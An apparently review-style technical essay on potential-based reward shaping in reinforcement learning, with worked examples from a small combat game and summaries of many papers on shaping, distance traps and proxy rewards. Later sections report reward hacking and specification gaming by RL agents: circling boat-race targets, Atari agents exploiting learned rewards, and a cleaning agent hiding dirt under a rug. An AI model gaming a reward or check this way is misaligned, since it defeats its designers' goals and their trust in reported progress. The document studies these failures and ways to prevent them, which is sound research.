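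In BabyAI, the method learned faster than unshaped training in four of six environments, gained little in a fifth and nothing in the sixth, with three runs per method in each. Smaller bonuses were safer but tended to help less. The method also requires a classifier to recognise when the agent has finished a subtask. Mirchandani and colleagues trained theirs on 15,000 pairs of positive and negative examples per subtask.

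Evidence from *Montezuma's Revenge*, a much harder Atari game, suggests that taking bonuses back can remove their benefit. Rewards in the game are far apart, so designers often add bonuses for exploring. Bahrpeyma reports that earlier methods for converting these bonuses to potential-based form did no better there than unshaped exploration. A newer method, ADOPS, kept the benefit. It uses the agent's value estimates to adjust a bonus only as much as needed to stop a worse action from looking better. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

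### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potentials as the agent improves, or compute them from what it has learned so far. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this is safe if the shaping reward has the form

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. When the agent leaves s′, the code must subtract the value that it added on arrival, even if the potential has changed since. The terms then cancel as they do for fixed potentials.

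An agent's policy can converge while the potentials are still changing, although many researchers had assumed the potentials must converge first. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, giving each state a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. Agents with either kind of shaping still learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without it. In a two-player coordination game, random potentials happened to help. Unshaped pairs learned the best joint policy less than a tenth of the time, and shaped pairs did so more often. Neither settled on a joint policy outside the game's original equilibria.

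The pairing is easy to break when a designer fades shaping out. The natural code multiplies the whole shaping reward by a weight w that falls over time, giving w[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]. Bahrpeyma points out that the weight belongs inside the potential. The safe form is γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w is the weight when the agent leaves s and w′ is the weight when it arrives at s′. The natural code's reward exceeds the safe form by γ(w − w′)Φ(s′) on every step, so it rewards the agent for being in a promising state while the weight falls.

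Suppose the weight falls from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.01 during a single match. A unit in Flank should lose about 0.005 for each step it delays the assault. With the natural code it gains about 0.002, so it waits until the weight reaches zero before assaulting. It waits only if the fade takes fewer than about 140 steps. Designers usually spread a fade over a whole training run, which makes the error per step tiny. Changing the weight only between matches removes the error, because the potential is then fixed within each match.

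Stored experience is a more likely source of trouble. Many learners keep old moves in a buffer and train on them repeatedly, by which time the potentials may have changed. Bahrpeyma warns against updating only the arrival half of a stored reward. If the potential of Flank was 0.5 when the unit waited there and is now 0.7, the half-updated reward is 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.193. Recomputing both halves with the current potential gives the correct figure, −0.007. The learner then faces a slightly different problem after each revision, and Bahrpeyma finds no general theory of how well it learns under these changes.

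### Turning any bonus into a potential

Advice about actions, such as "move right or down", is hard to express as a potential because a potential measures how good a state is. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to convert any bonus automatically. While the agent learns its main task, it also learns a second value function Φ(s, a), over states and actions, whose reward is the negative of the bonus. The shaping reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where each term uses the value Φ had when the agent visited that state and action. Once Φ has settled, Φ(s, a) equals minus the bonus plus the expected γΦ(s′, a′), so the shaping reward equals the bonus on average.

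Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the far corner and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Agents that received the bonus directly got worse over 100 episodes, because they learned to keep collecting it without reaching the goal. Agents with the converted bonus learned faster than agents with no bonus. The researchers claimed that the conversion could not change the best policy as long as Φ started at zero.

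That claim was wrong. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, traced the error to the proof, which subtracts the initial value of Φ from the agent's Q-values at every step. It should subtract the current value, which stops being zero as soon as Φ starts being updated. The current value also differs between actions, so subtracting it can change how the actions rank.

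The small game shows why the claim could not have held. Suppose a designer gives a bonus of 0.01 for each step of waiting in Flank and none for assaulting. For a unit that keeps waiting, Φ settles at −1 for waiting and 0 for assaulting. The shaping reward for another wait is then 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01, which is the original bonus. Waiting for ever is worth 1 and an assault 0.5, the same as if the designer had added the bonus directly, so the conversion does the same harm as the bonus.

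Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a two-by-two grid with a bonus for moving away from the goal. Agents using the published method never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding the current Φ(s, a) back whenever the agent compares actions corrects the error. In the small game, that gives 0 for waiting and 0.5 for assaulting. The corrected agents found the shortest route, but they learned more slowly than unshaped agents when the advice was good. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to Φ, which keeps falling for actions that earn a bonus. By the time the agent adds it back, it is more negative than when it entered the reward, so the advised action looks worse than it should.

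Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the original reward and learns Φ separately, as before. It then chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes. Since Φ comes from the reversed bonus, subtracting it favours the advised actions. With the bonus for waiting in Flank, the unit would wait until ξ fell below 0.5 and assault from then on. Once ξ reaches zero, the advice has no direct effect, and its earlier influence never entered the Q-values as reward. The agent still has to explore enough after that to correct any estimates it neglected while following bad advice.

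In the tests, this method found the shortest route on the small grid despite bad advice, and with good advice it beat unshaped learning on the large grid and on a pole-balancing task. But Behboudian and colleagues chose how fast to fade the advice based on whether it was good or bad. On the small grid, they faded out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who does not know whether the advice is good must guess how fast to fade it, and if the advice is bad, a slow fade would leave the agent following it for longer.

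## Correct potentials that still slow learning

A shaping reward can have the right form and still leave an agent stuck until training ends, since the theorem does not cover how fast the agent learns. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrary amount.

### A detour that looks like a mistake

Suppose a unit starts 10 squares from an enemy position. A frontal attack takes ten moves and wins one match in five. Going round to the flank takes twenty moves and wins half the time, but the first three moves lead directly away from the enemy. The designer chooses the potential Φ = −distance/10, with γ at 0.99. A step towards the enemy, from 10 to 9, then earns

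0.99 × (−0.9) − (−1.0) = 0.109

and a step back, from 10 to 11, earns

0.99 × (−1.1) − (−1.0) = −0.089

Flanking is still the best policy. On the win reward alone, the flanking route is worth about 0.41 and the frontal attack about 0.18, and shaping adds exactly 1 to both. But the agent has to learn these totals by playing, and it starts by learning about single steps. If all estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, trying each move once gives an estimate of about 0.011 for stepping forward and about −0.009 for stepping back. The agent then steps forward whenever it isn't exploring. If it picks at random among four moves 5 per cent of the time, it will open with three steps back about once in 500,000 matches. An unshaped agent that has learned nothing yet picks all its moves at random, so it opens that way in one match out of 64.

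The false impression does fade. Stepping back gives a shaping reward of −0.089 and returning gives 0.11, so after many visits the estimates for the two moves become almost equal. By then, though, the unit will probably have won a few matches from the front, and the win reward will make the frontal attack look better than a route the unit has never completed. An agent trained without shaping can form the same habit, but the potential makes this more likely by steering the unit towards the front in nearly all the early matches.

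From any state s, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s) whatever the agent does. A learner that scores each move by the discounted total reward through the end of the match therefore avoids the false impression, but it also gains nothing from the shaping. Potentials can help or mislead only a learner that judges a move by the next few rewards plus an estimate of the rest.

### Traps in distance rewards

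The clearest experiments on such traps are in *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019). In the first task, an agent moves along a warped circular track for five steps. Its reward is 1 if it ends at the goal, and otherwise the negative of its remaining straight-line distance to the goal. One point on the track is closer to the goal than the points around it, so from there the agent has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. Training drove the agent to that point and kept it there because the point is a local optimum, where every small change lowers the reward although a large one would raise it.

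This distance reward is not strictly potential-based, but it has nearly the same effect as an undiscounted potential of minus the distance that is not set to zero at the time-out. Reaching the goal is still the best policy, but a failed run that ends near the goal keeps a higher total than one that ends far away. Under a correct potential, all failed runs have the same total, so the pull towards the trap weakens as the agent learns. The experiments therefore show a more severe form of the problem than a correct potential would cause.

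Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs the agent twice from the same start with the same goal. Each run treats the place where the other one ended as an "anti-goal". A run that misses the goal receives

min[0, −(distance to the goal) + (distance to the anti-goal)]

Suppose one run ends against a wall, 3 units from the goal, and a second ends partway round the wall, 6 units from the goal and 5 from where the first run ended. The second run receives a reward of −6 + 5 = −1. If it had stopped beside the first, 3.5 units from the goal and 0.5 from the first run's endpoint, it would have received −3.5 + 0.5 = −3, so going round the wall earns more than stopping against it. Because the closer run is usually the trapped one, the method leaves it out of the update unless it reached the goal or the two runs ended near each other. Once the agent reaches the goal regularly, only the reward for success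 remains.

In a continuous maze, agents trained with the plain distance reward did not reach the goal in any of five training runs, while agents trained with Sibling Rivalry learned to reach it in all five. Two methods that use only the success reward rarely found the goal. The result was similar in a U-shaped maze for a two-level agent, whose upper level chose subgoals for a controller that moved a simulated four-legged "ant". With the distance reward, the upper level never got the ant around the dividing wall.

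A distance reward can trap agents even in tasks without walls. Trott and colleagues also had agents switch pixels on and off to match a picture. Early random switching mostly made the match worse, so agents with the distance reward learned to stop switching and made no progress. Agents that built structures in the game Minecraft stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes for the same reason. A combat agent could plausibly learn to stop attacking if its first attacks mostly make its position worse. Sibling Rivalry overcame the problem in both tasks, but it needs two complete runs from the same start before each update. In the longest U-shaped maze, it also needed a carefully chosen threshold for including the closer run.

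Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, object that anti-goals can create new local optima, with no guarantee that the agent ever solves the task. Trott and colleagues had the same worry about fixed anti-goals, but their own anti-goals move as the agent's behaviour changes, so the objection applies less to their method. Hlynsson and Wiskott propose measuring distance by the number of actions the agent needs. They train a network on random play to predict the discounted reward to come, use the prediction as a potential and fade it out over training.

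If the goal is m steps away, this potential is about γᵐ. Each step of a necessary detour then gets a shaping reward of zero and each wasted step gets a negative one, so the shaping no longer penalizes a necessary retreat. The shaping helped in the test environment with the most states. However, random play has to reach the goal often enough to train the network, and in many games it doesn't.

### Scale and offset

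Even a perfect potential can fail if it doesn't fit the learner's starting estimates. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used each state's value under the best policy as the potential for an agent on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned the route quickly when its estimates started at 0, but had not learned it after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

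The explanation lies in the first update. If every estimate starts at Q₀, trying an action raises its estimate only when

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

where r is the ordinary reward for the step and F the shaping reward. With the ideal potential, a correct move earns exactly zero in total and any other move earns less. If Q₀ is 1, even correct moves lower their estimates, and the agent has to try everything repeatedly. If Q₀ is −1, a wrong move can raise its estimate, and the agent may go on repeating whatever it tried first.

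The designer can correct the mismatch without changing the network by adding a constant c to every non-final potential. This changes each reward by −(1 − γ)c but does not change the best policy. Müller and Kudenko derive the constant needed, c = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀, for tasks with the same ordinary reward r on nearly every step. In their grid tests with a reward only at the goal, this constant was the only one they tried that led to the best route within 250,000 steps.

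The correction has a drawback when each step carries a penalty. With r = −1, γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, the constant is −20. Final states must keep a potential of zero, so the constant adds 20 to the reward for any ending, including time-outs. In some runs the agent then learned very fast, while in others it kept going back to squares where an earlier episode had run out of time. This problem didn't appear when an agent with a neural network learned Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The offset that cancelled the step penalty gave the best policies in that task across ten runs.

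The scale of the potentials also affects how fast the agent learns. If Q₀ is 0 and only winning carries a reward, Müller and Kudenko's conditions keep the potentials between 0 and the reward for winning. The small game's potentials of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 are within that range. Suppose the designer finds the shaping too weak and multiplies them by ten. A successful assault from Flank now gives 1 − 7 = −6, while each step of waiting gives −0.07. The larger potentials are still valid, and assaulting is still best, since it is worth −6.5 on average and waiting forever adds up to −7. But at a learning rate of 0.1, even an agent that already has the correct estimate for an assault must wait about 2,600 times before its estimate for waiting falls to −6.5. With the original potentials, the estimate for waiting falls to that of an assault after about 340 waits.

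Positive potentials can also penalize small steps forward, because a move that raises the potential by less than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ earns a negative shaping reward. If the unit needs 60 equal steps to get from Near to Flank, each adds 0.005 to the potential, and each step in roughly the last two thirds of the advance, after the potential passes 0.495, brings a small penalty. Waiting brings a larger penalty, but an action the unit has never tried keeps its estimate of 0 and so looks better than advancing or waiting. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem with potentials that grow exponentially.

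Each time a potential is revised during training, the mismatch can return. Müller and Kudenko caution that estimates learned under the old potential may be too high or too low for the new one, and they leave the remedy to future work.

### How much time a good potential saves

Whether a subgoal potential helps at all can depend on its shape. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked ten people to name two subgoals each for an agent crossing four connected rooms. One potential was high only while the agent stood on a subgoal. The other rose by a fixed amount each time the agent reached a subgoal and did not fall afterwards, like the potential for the numbered flags.

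| Four-rooms task | Episodes until the agent needed at most 50 steps | Steps per episode at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 53.9 | 24.9 |
| Potential high only at the subgoals | 376 | 552 |
| Potential that rises with each subgoal | 35.9 | 19.1 |

Both potentials have the valid form. The first one penalises the agent for leaving a subgoal, even in the right direction, which probably explains the slow learning. The penalty cancels the earlier reward for arriving, but the agent needs many visits to learn this. An equivalent potential in the small game would be 0.4 in Near and zero in Flank, giving the agent a penalty of 0.4 for advancing.

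The advantage of the rising potential over no shaping was not statistically significant here, and randomly placed subgoals did almost as well as the participants' choices. Okudo and Yamada estimate that about 65 per cent of the random subgoals lay on a best route anyway. In a robot-arm task, where no random subgoals lay on a best route, the participants' subgoals gave a final success rate of 73 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for random subgoals and 63 per cent without shaping, but these differences were not significant either. Performance also depended on the size of the increment per subgoal. The best increment in both navigation tasks was a hundredth of the goal reward. In the four-rooms task, an increment equal to the whole goal reward hurt performance, as expected from Müller and Kudenko's limit.

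A nearly ideal potential may still bring no measurable gain. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) computed one from the mathematical solution of a trading game between a broker and a trader. The solution is not quite exact because it ignores the game's limit on trading speed. The paper used PPO, a learning method that adjusts the policy directly in small steps. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95 per cent interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and did better in three of five matched pairs of runs. It also made the reward per step about 75 per cent more variable. Shaping may have made so little difference to the payoff because PPO commonly evaluates moves using actual rewards over many steps, and the potentials largely cancel over that span.

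*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) found a different benefit of potentials, which was less variation between training runs. A simulated humanoid robot was trained with PPO to run at commanded speeds, with ten runs for each of three rewards. The base reward was mainly for matching the commanded speed and turning rate. The second added direct rewards for an upright posture, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs, and the third added the same three terms as potentials. All three reached similar performance, and the potentials sped up learning only marginally. But the variance between runs at the end of training was 0.946 with potentials, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for the base reward alone.

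The potentials were also much easier to tune. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each added term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. When the terms were potentials, performance changed little, whereas large direct rewards made the robot sacrifice running for posture. At the tuned weights, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with direct rewards, almost exactly the designers' target, and 0.639 metres with potentials, so the target influenced the final gait less with potentials.

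Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to games. The base reward gives feedback at every step, so shaping has less room to speed up learning than it would with a reward for winning. The researchers also left the discount factor out of the shaping formula because it made training unstable, and so they lost the formal guarantee. They attribute the instability to the discount's effect on the size and sign of the shaping rewards. The robot makes 100 decisions a second, so the improvement at each step is tiny, and discounting can turn a tiny improvement into a penalty.

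*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves how much a good value estimate can reduce learning time under stated conditions. The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ(s) of each state's best value, and a factor β large enough that the true value never exceeds βṼ(s). The learner caps its own estimates at βṼ(s) and scales its bonuses for rarely tried actions by Ṽ. When the cap shows that an action must be worse than the best alternative, the learner soon drops that action and every state it could reach only through it. The reward lost to poor actions during training then depends mainly on the number of remaining states, which can be far smaller than the total.

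Results in simulated mazes fit the theory. When the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at the left end, the estimate let it ignore the right half, and it learned much faster. In a corridor with only one way to go, the gain was small. Poor estimates hurt learning most in corridors, where few routes lead to the goal.

Gupta and colleagues do not add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, so their proof concerns how useful the designer's information is and does not apply directly to ordinary shaping. It still helps explain why straight-line distance is a poor guide to a flanking move. Suppose a distance-based estimate gives a square on the detour 0.1 when its true value is 0.48. Then β must be at least 4.8. Even at β = 4.8, a dead end with an estimate of 0.3 has a cap of 1.44, which is higher than the reward for winning, so the estimate cannot rule the dead end out.

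### Several learners at once

A bad potential slows learning for a single agent that explores enough, but when several agents learn together, it can change which policies they settle on. Potential-based shaping preserves the game's Nash equilibria, but a game may have several, and what the agents try early on affects which one they reach.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, 2013) demonstrates this with the two-player coordination game from the earlier tests of random potentials. The first player chooses between a safe branch, worth 5 points, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each player picks one of two actions, and they get 10 points if the actions match and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe branch and matching on the risky one are both equilibria.

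Pairs trained without shaping rarely reached the 10-point outcome. Potentials that favoured matching made it much more common, while potentials that favoured the safe branch made the pairs settle for 5 points every time. More training would be unlikely to help those pairs, since neither player gains by changing its choice alone. Devlin also tried potentials meant to encourage mismatching, and pairs trained with these did even better than those encouraged to match. The potentials had led them onto the risky branch, where they learned to match on their own. No pair settled on mismatching, which is not an equilibrium.

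Devlin had already tested shaping in simulated robot football, where a team of keepers tries to keep the ball from a smaller team of takers. The first potential rewarded keepers for spreading out. Three learning keepers on a 20-metre-square pitch held the ball longer with this shaping than without it, even at the end of training.

Shaping had mixed results for two learning takers playing against three pre-programmed keepers. Some teams had a potential that encouraged the takers to spread out, some had advice that one taker should tackle and the other mark, and others had both. On the two smallest pitches, takers learned quickly with or without shaping. On a 40-metre pitch, all the shaped teams started significantly ahead, so an experiment that ended after an hour would have suggested that shaping worked. But the unshaped takers had caught up after two hours of training, and by eight hours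 they were winning the ball significantly sooner than the shaped ones. On a 50-metre pitch, the shaped takers kept their lead for about eight hours, and the unshaped ones never significantly overtook them.

Devlin attributes the reversal on the 40-metre pitch to the agents converging on a worse joint policy. That is plausible, but nobody has computed the equilibria of simulated football, so the experiment cannot show whether they reached a worse equilibrium or had not finished learning.

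In larger teams, the simpler potential, which encouraged takers to spread out, helped more than the advice about roles. Teams of three or four takers shaped this way ended up significantly better than unshaped takers on the 40-metre pitch, as did teams of four on the 50-metre pitch. Devlin had designed the role advice for one tackler and one marker. With several markers, it did not specify which opponent each should mark, so the markers kept switching.

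## Rewarding a means as if it were the end

A correct potential can slow an agent down, but it never makes stalling the best policy. A plain bonus for being in a useful state can. Suppose the designer of the small game gives the unit 0.02 for every step it waits in Flank, because good players hold that position. Next to a reward of 1 for winning, the bonus looks harmless. But with γ at 0.99, waiting forever is worth

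0.02 + 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.99² × 0.02 + … = 0.02 / 0.01 = 2.0

and an assault is worth only 0.5, so the best policy never attacks. A time limit does not remove the problem. A unit that reaches Flank with 98 steps left can still collect about 1.25 by waiting for the time-out.

Even a much smaller bonus would stall the unit. Waiting one step before the assault lowers its expected return from 0.5 to 0.495, so any bonus above 0.005 makes waiting worthwhile, at that step and at every later one. In general, the bonus must stay below (1 − γ)p to prevent this, where p is the chance that an assault wins. That limit falls to 0.002 against an enemy who loses only one assault in five, and to 0.0005 against the original enemy if γ is 0.999. Instead of lowering the bonus, the designer could raise the reward for winning. With the original γ and a bonus of 0.02 a step, the reward would have to be above 4 to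 make the assault better than waiting, or above 10 against the tougher enemy.

### A three-state example

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse a more general form of this mistake. They separate terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. In their example, an agent can stay or move in each of three states. In the common state, its reward is 0 and a move succeeds only with a small probability ε. A successful move takes it to the instrumental goal, where its reward is −1 per step. The next move takes it to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M, and from there it always returns to the common state. The process never ends, and the aim is to maximise average reward per step.

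If M = 20 and ε = 1/30, an agent that always moves spends on average 30 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal, so it earns 19 every 32 steps. Suppose the designer knows that the instrumental goal leads to the big reward, and so gives the agent +1 there instead of −1.

| Policy | True average per step | Average under the designer's reward |
|---|---|---|
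| Always move | 19/32 ≈ 0.59 | 21/32 ≈ 0.66 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1 |

The agent trained on the designer's reward stays at the instrumental goal, which gives it the lowest possible true average reward. Any reward above about 0.65 for the instrumental goal would also make it stay. The designer's reward for the terminal goal is 20 times that for the instrumental goal, but the agent can be at the terminal goal for only one step in 32. If moves out of the common state succeeded one time in 15, a round would take 17 steps and always moving would average about 1.24 per step. The agent would then keep moving, and the same mistake would do no harm.

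### How small the mistake can be

Marklund and colleagues define the mistake as conflating reward with value. A proxy reward does this if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV*

where r is the true reward, V* is the value of each state under the best policy, and β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. Since the process never ends, V* counts how far the rewards from a state onwards exceed the long-run average. With the common state set at 0, V* is about 17.8 at the instrumental goal and 19.4 at the terminal goal. The two values are close even though the rewards are −1 and 20. The designer's +1 corresponds to a β of about 0.11, and anything above about 0.09 is enough to make the agent stay.

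Their main theorem covers any fixed degree of conflation, however slight. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1. The proof rests on comparing the two policies in the table. Staying is better under a proxy r̂ when

r̂(instrumental) > [r̂(common) + ε r̂(terminal)] / (1 + ε)

A smaller ε reduces the weight of the terminal reward on the right. A larger M raises the value of the instrumental goal, so even a small share of that value outweighs the loss of 1. To establish a degree of at least β, the proof requires ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². If β is 0.1, M must exceed 900, so the proof's conditions are far stricter than the example requires.

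A triangle whose corners are the three states also gives a geometric explanation. Each policy is a point in the triangle, placed according to the share of time it spends in each state. The terminal goal is the top corner, and no policy spends more than 1/32 of its time there, so the possible policies fill only a thin sliver along the bottom edge. The average reward rises steadily in one direction across the triangle, and the best policy is the corner of the sliver that lies farthest in that direction. For the true reward, that direction is almost straight up, so the best policy is the sliver's peak, where the agent always moves. But the sliver's upper edge is nearly flat, so tilting the direction slightly towards the instrumental goal shifts the best policy from the peak to the end of that edge, where the agent never leaves the instrumental goal.

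At the extreme, β is 1 and the designer rewards value itself. If ε is 1/30, the agent then stays for any M above about 1.04. In the small game, Flank has a value of exactly 0.5, and rewarding the unit with 0.5 for each step there would make waiting worth 50. The same 0.5 would be ideal as a potential for Flank.

Designers can create such a reward by accident. They often train a network to infer a reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge a clip partly by where it leads, and each comparison is between single moves from the same state, the standard method learns the value function instead of the reward.

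### When winning ends the game

Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in environments where the agent can visit some high-reward states only rarely, but can visit other states with high value and low reward as often as it likes. They have proved this only for their three-state example, and they think their exact definition of conflation is probably too narrow for real tasks.

A game that ends on winning has the first property in its strongest form, because the learner's return stops with the match and can include the reward for winning only once. Flank has the second property, since it has the highest value in the small game, gives no reward of its own and lets the unit stay. If the learner also counted later matches, an assaulting unit would win an average of half a match every three steps, or 0.17 per step, and only a waiting bonus above that limit would stall it. The limit would be low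 again in a game with a long opening, at about 0.0017 if each match took 300 steps.

Agents in arcade games have pursued a rewarded means instead of the end. An agent in a boat-racing game was rewarded for hitting targets along the course and learned to circle through the same targets without finishing the lap. Marklund and colleagues also discuss *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which describes agents trained on nine games with reward functions learned from comparisons of clips. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned function rewarded being on the rung. In Private Eye, the agent paced below a window where a suspect was hiding.

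Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of games from their agents, so the agent in Montezuma's Revenge could return to its goal, though slowly, by playing on into the next game. Marklund and colleagues say it could not return because completing the level ended the game. The cause of the misplaced reward is also less clear than their example suggests. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze a learned reward function and trained a new agent on it. In three games, the predicted reward then rose while the score collapsed. Those reward functions were learned from comparisons based on the game score, so human foresight played no part in them. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing. A network that learns from 25-step clips may give some of the credit for a goal to the moments just before it.

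Their experiments with human labellers fit the theory better. The labellers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this created "reward pits" where agents repeated fruitless movements. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. Having a labeller give feedback throughout training can correct such faults, provided the labeller recognises them as failures.

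### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy can be safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J(π) < J(π′) and Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′)

where J is the expected true return and Ĵ the expected proxy return. In other words, an agent could switch from π′ to π, improve its proxy return and get worse at the task.

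This can happen even when the bonus doesn't change which policy is best. Suppose the bonus for waiting in Flank is 0.004, which is under the limit, and there are two units. One goes to Flank and waits forever. The other has only a 1 per cent chance of leaving Far at each step, but then attacks without delay.

| Policy, starting in Far | True return | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Advance and assault | 0.490 | 0.490 |
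| Hesitate, then advance and assault | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| Advance and wait forever | 0 | 0.392 |

Assaulting at once is still best. But a learner that switched from hesitating to waiting would raise its shaped return and stop winning. Whether it later discovered the assault would depend on how it explored.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping meets this condition because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. In the proof, a policy's expected return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small change in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other,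 and any policy that gives every action some probability can be changed in this way. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies are considered, because both sets allow the same kind of change.

For any finite list of policies, some useful proxy is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by excluding lists of policies whose visit frequencies all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, but rewarding it for only the attic is not, because cleaning the attic would then score higher than cleaning both other rooms, though that is worth more.

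*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this standard is too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues largely concede the point. Their definition counts a proxy as hackable if it reverses the ranking of any two policies, including policies that training would never reach, and a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. They cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem is best read as ruling out a blanket guarantee against hacking. A designer whose bonus is not potential-based has to rely on something else, such as limits on the policies or on the amount of training.

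### Limiting the policies or the training

One simple way to limit the policies is to let the unit wait in Flank for at most ten steps. If it cannot retreat, it then has to assault, so the bonus delays the assault only briefly. But if it can step back to Near and return, it can collect the bonus on ten of every twelve steps, which is still worth far more than an assault.

Limiting the training works when a proxy is a good guide at first but a bad one later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why this happens. As training raises the proxy return, the true return usually rises too, as long as the two rewards broadly agree. Eventually the policy reaches a limit on what is possible in the environment, such as never taking a certain action. Training can then improve the proxy only by moving along that limit, which may lower the true return.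 In small environments with randomly generated rewards, the true return fell after an initial rise in 19.3 per cent of experiments. This figure does not estimate how often designers' bonuses fail, because designers do not choose them at random.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop training. The designer sets an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, where an angle of zero means that they rank all policies in the same order. Training stops when the gain in proxy return, per unit of change in the policy's visit frequencies, drops below sin θ times the size of the proxy reward. Until then, return is guaranteed to rise under every possible true reward within that angle. The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment, but because it is designed for the worst case, it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending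 on the environment.

They also found that the fall was less severe for short-sighted agents. The small game behaves the same way. With γ at 0.9, the limit on the waiting bonus rises from 0.005 to 0.05, so a bonus of 0.02 does no harm.

Game designers can often measure the win rate directly, so they can use the simpler rule of saving the agent at regular intervals and keeping the version that wins most. This limits the damage from drift, but it cannot produce an agent better than the best one reached during training.

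### Making the true return a constraint

A designer who knows how an agent might exploit the proxy can limit that behaviour directly. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, the agent could gain proxy reward by covering dirt with a rug or by picking it up and never delivering it. Each unit of dirt covered or still being carried at the end counted as a violation, and the rest of the dirt it handled was delivered, so the gain in proxy reward equalled the true reward plus the number of violations. A hard limit of K violations would therefore guarantee a true reward of at least the proxy gain minus K. The experiment penalised each violation instead of setting a hard limit, so it did not have this guarantee. In most games the designer would also struggle to list every exploit in advance.

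Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, put the constraint on the true return itself. Their agent maximises the true return plus a bonus, on condition that its true return equals the best achievable. Nobody knows the best achievable return, so they train a second policy on the true reward alone and use it as the reference. The main policy learns from

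(1 + α) × true reward + bonus

where α rises when the policy earns less true reward than the reference and falls when it earns more. They tested the method on 61 Atari games with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Simply adding the bonus gave a 49 per cent chance of beating an agent trained on the game score alone, so on average it made no difference. With the constraint the chance was 65 per cent. The constrained agents also did about as well as the unconstrained ones in the games where the bonus helped. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method might work for shaping rewards too.

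Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, took up that suggestion but used a different reference policy. In hard robot tasks, a policy trained only on the true reward often performs too poorly to be a useful reference, so they compare the main policy with one trained only on the designer's shaped reward. Each policy collects half the experience, and both learn from all of it. Across 29 simulated robot tasks, the method had a 62 per cent chance of beating standard training on carefully engineered shaped rewards.

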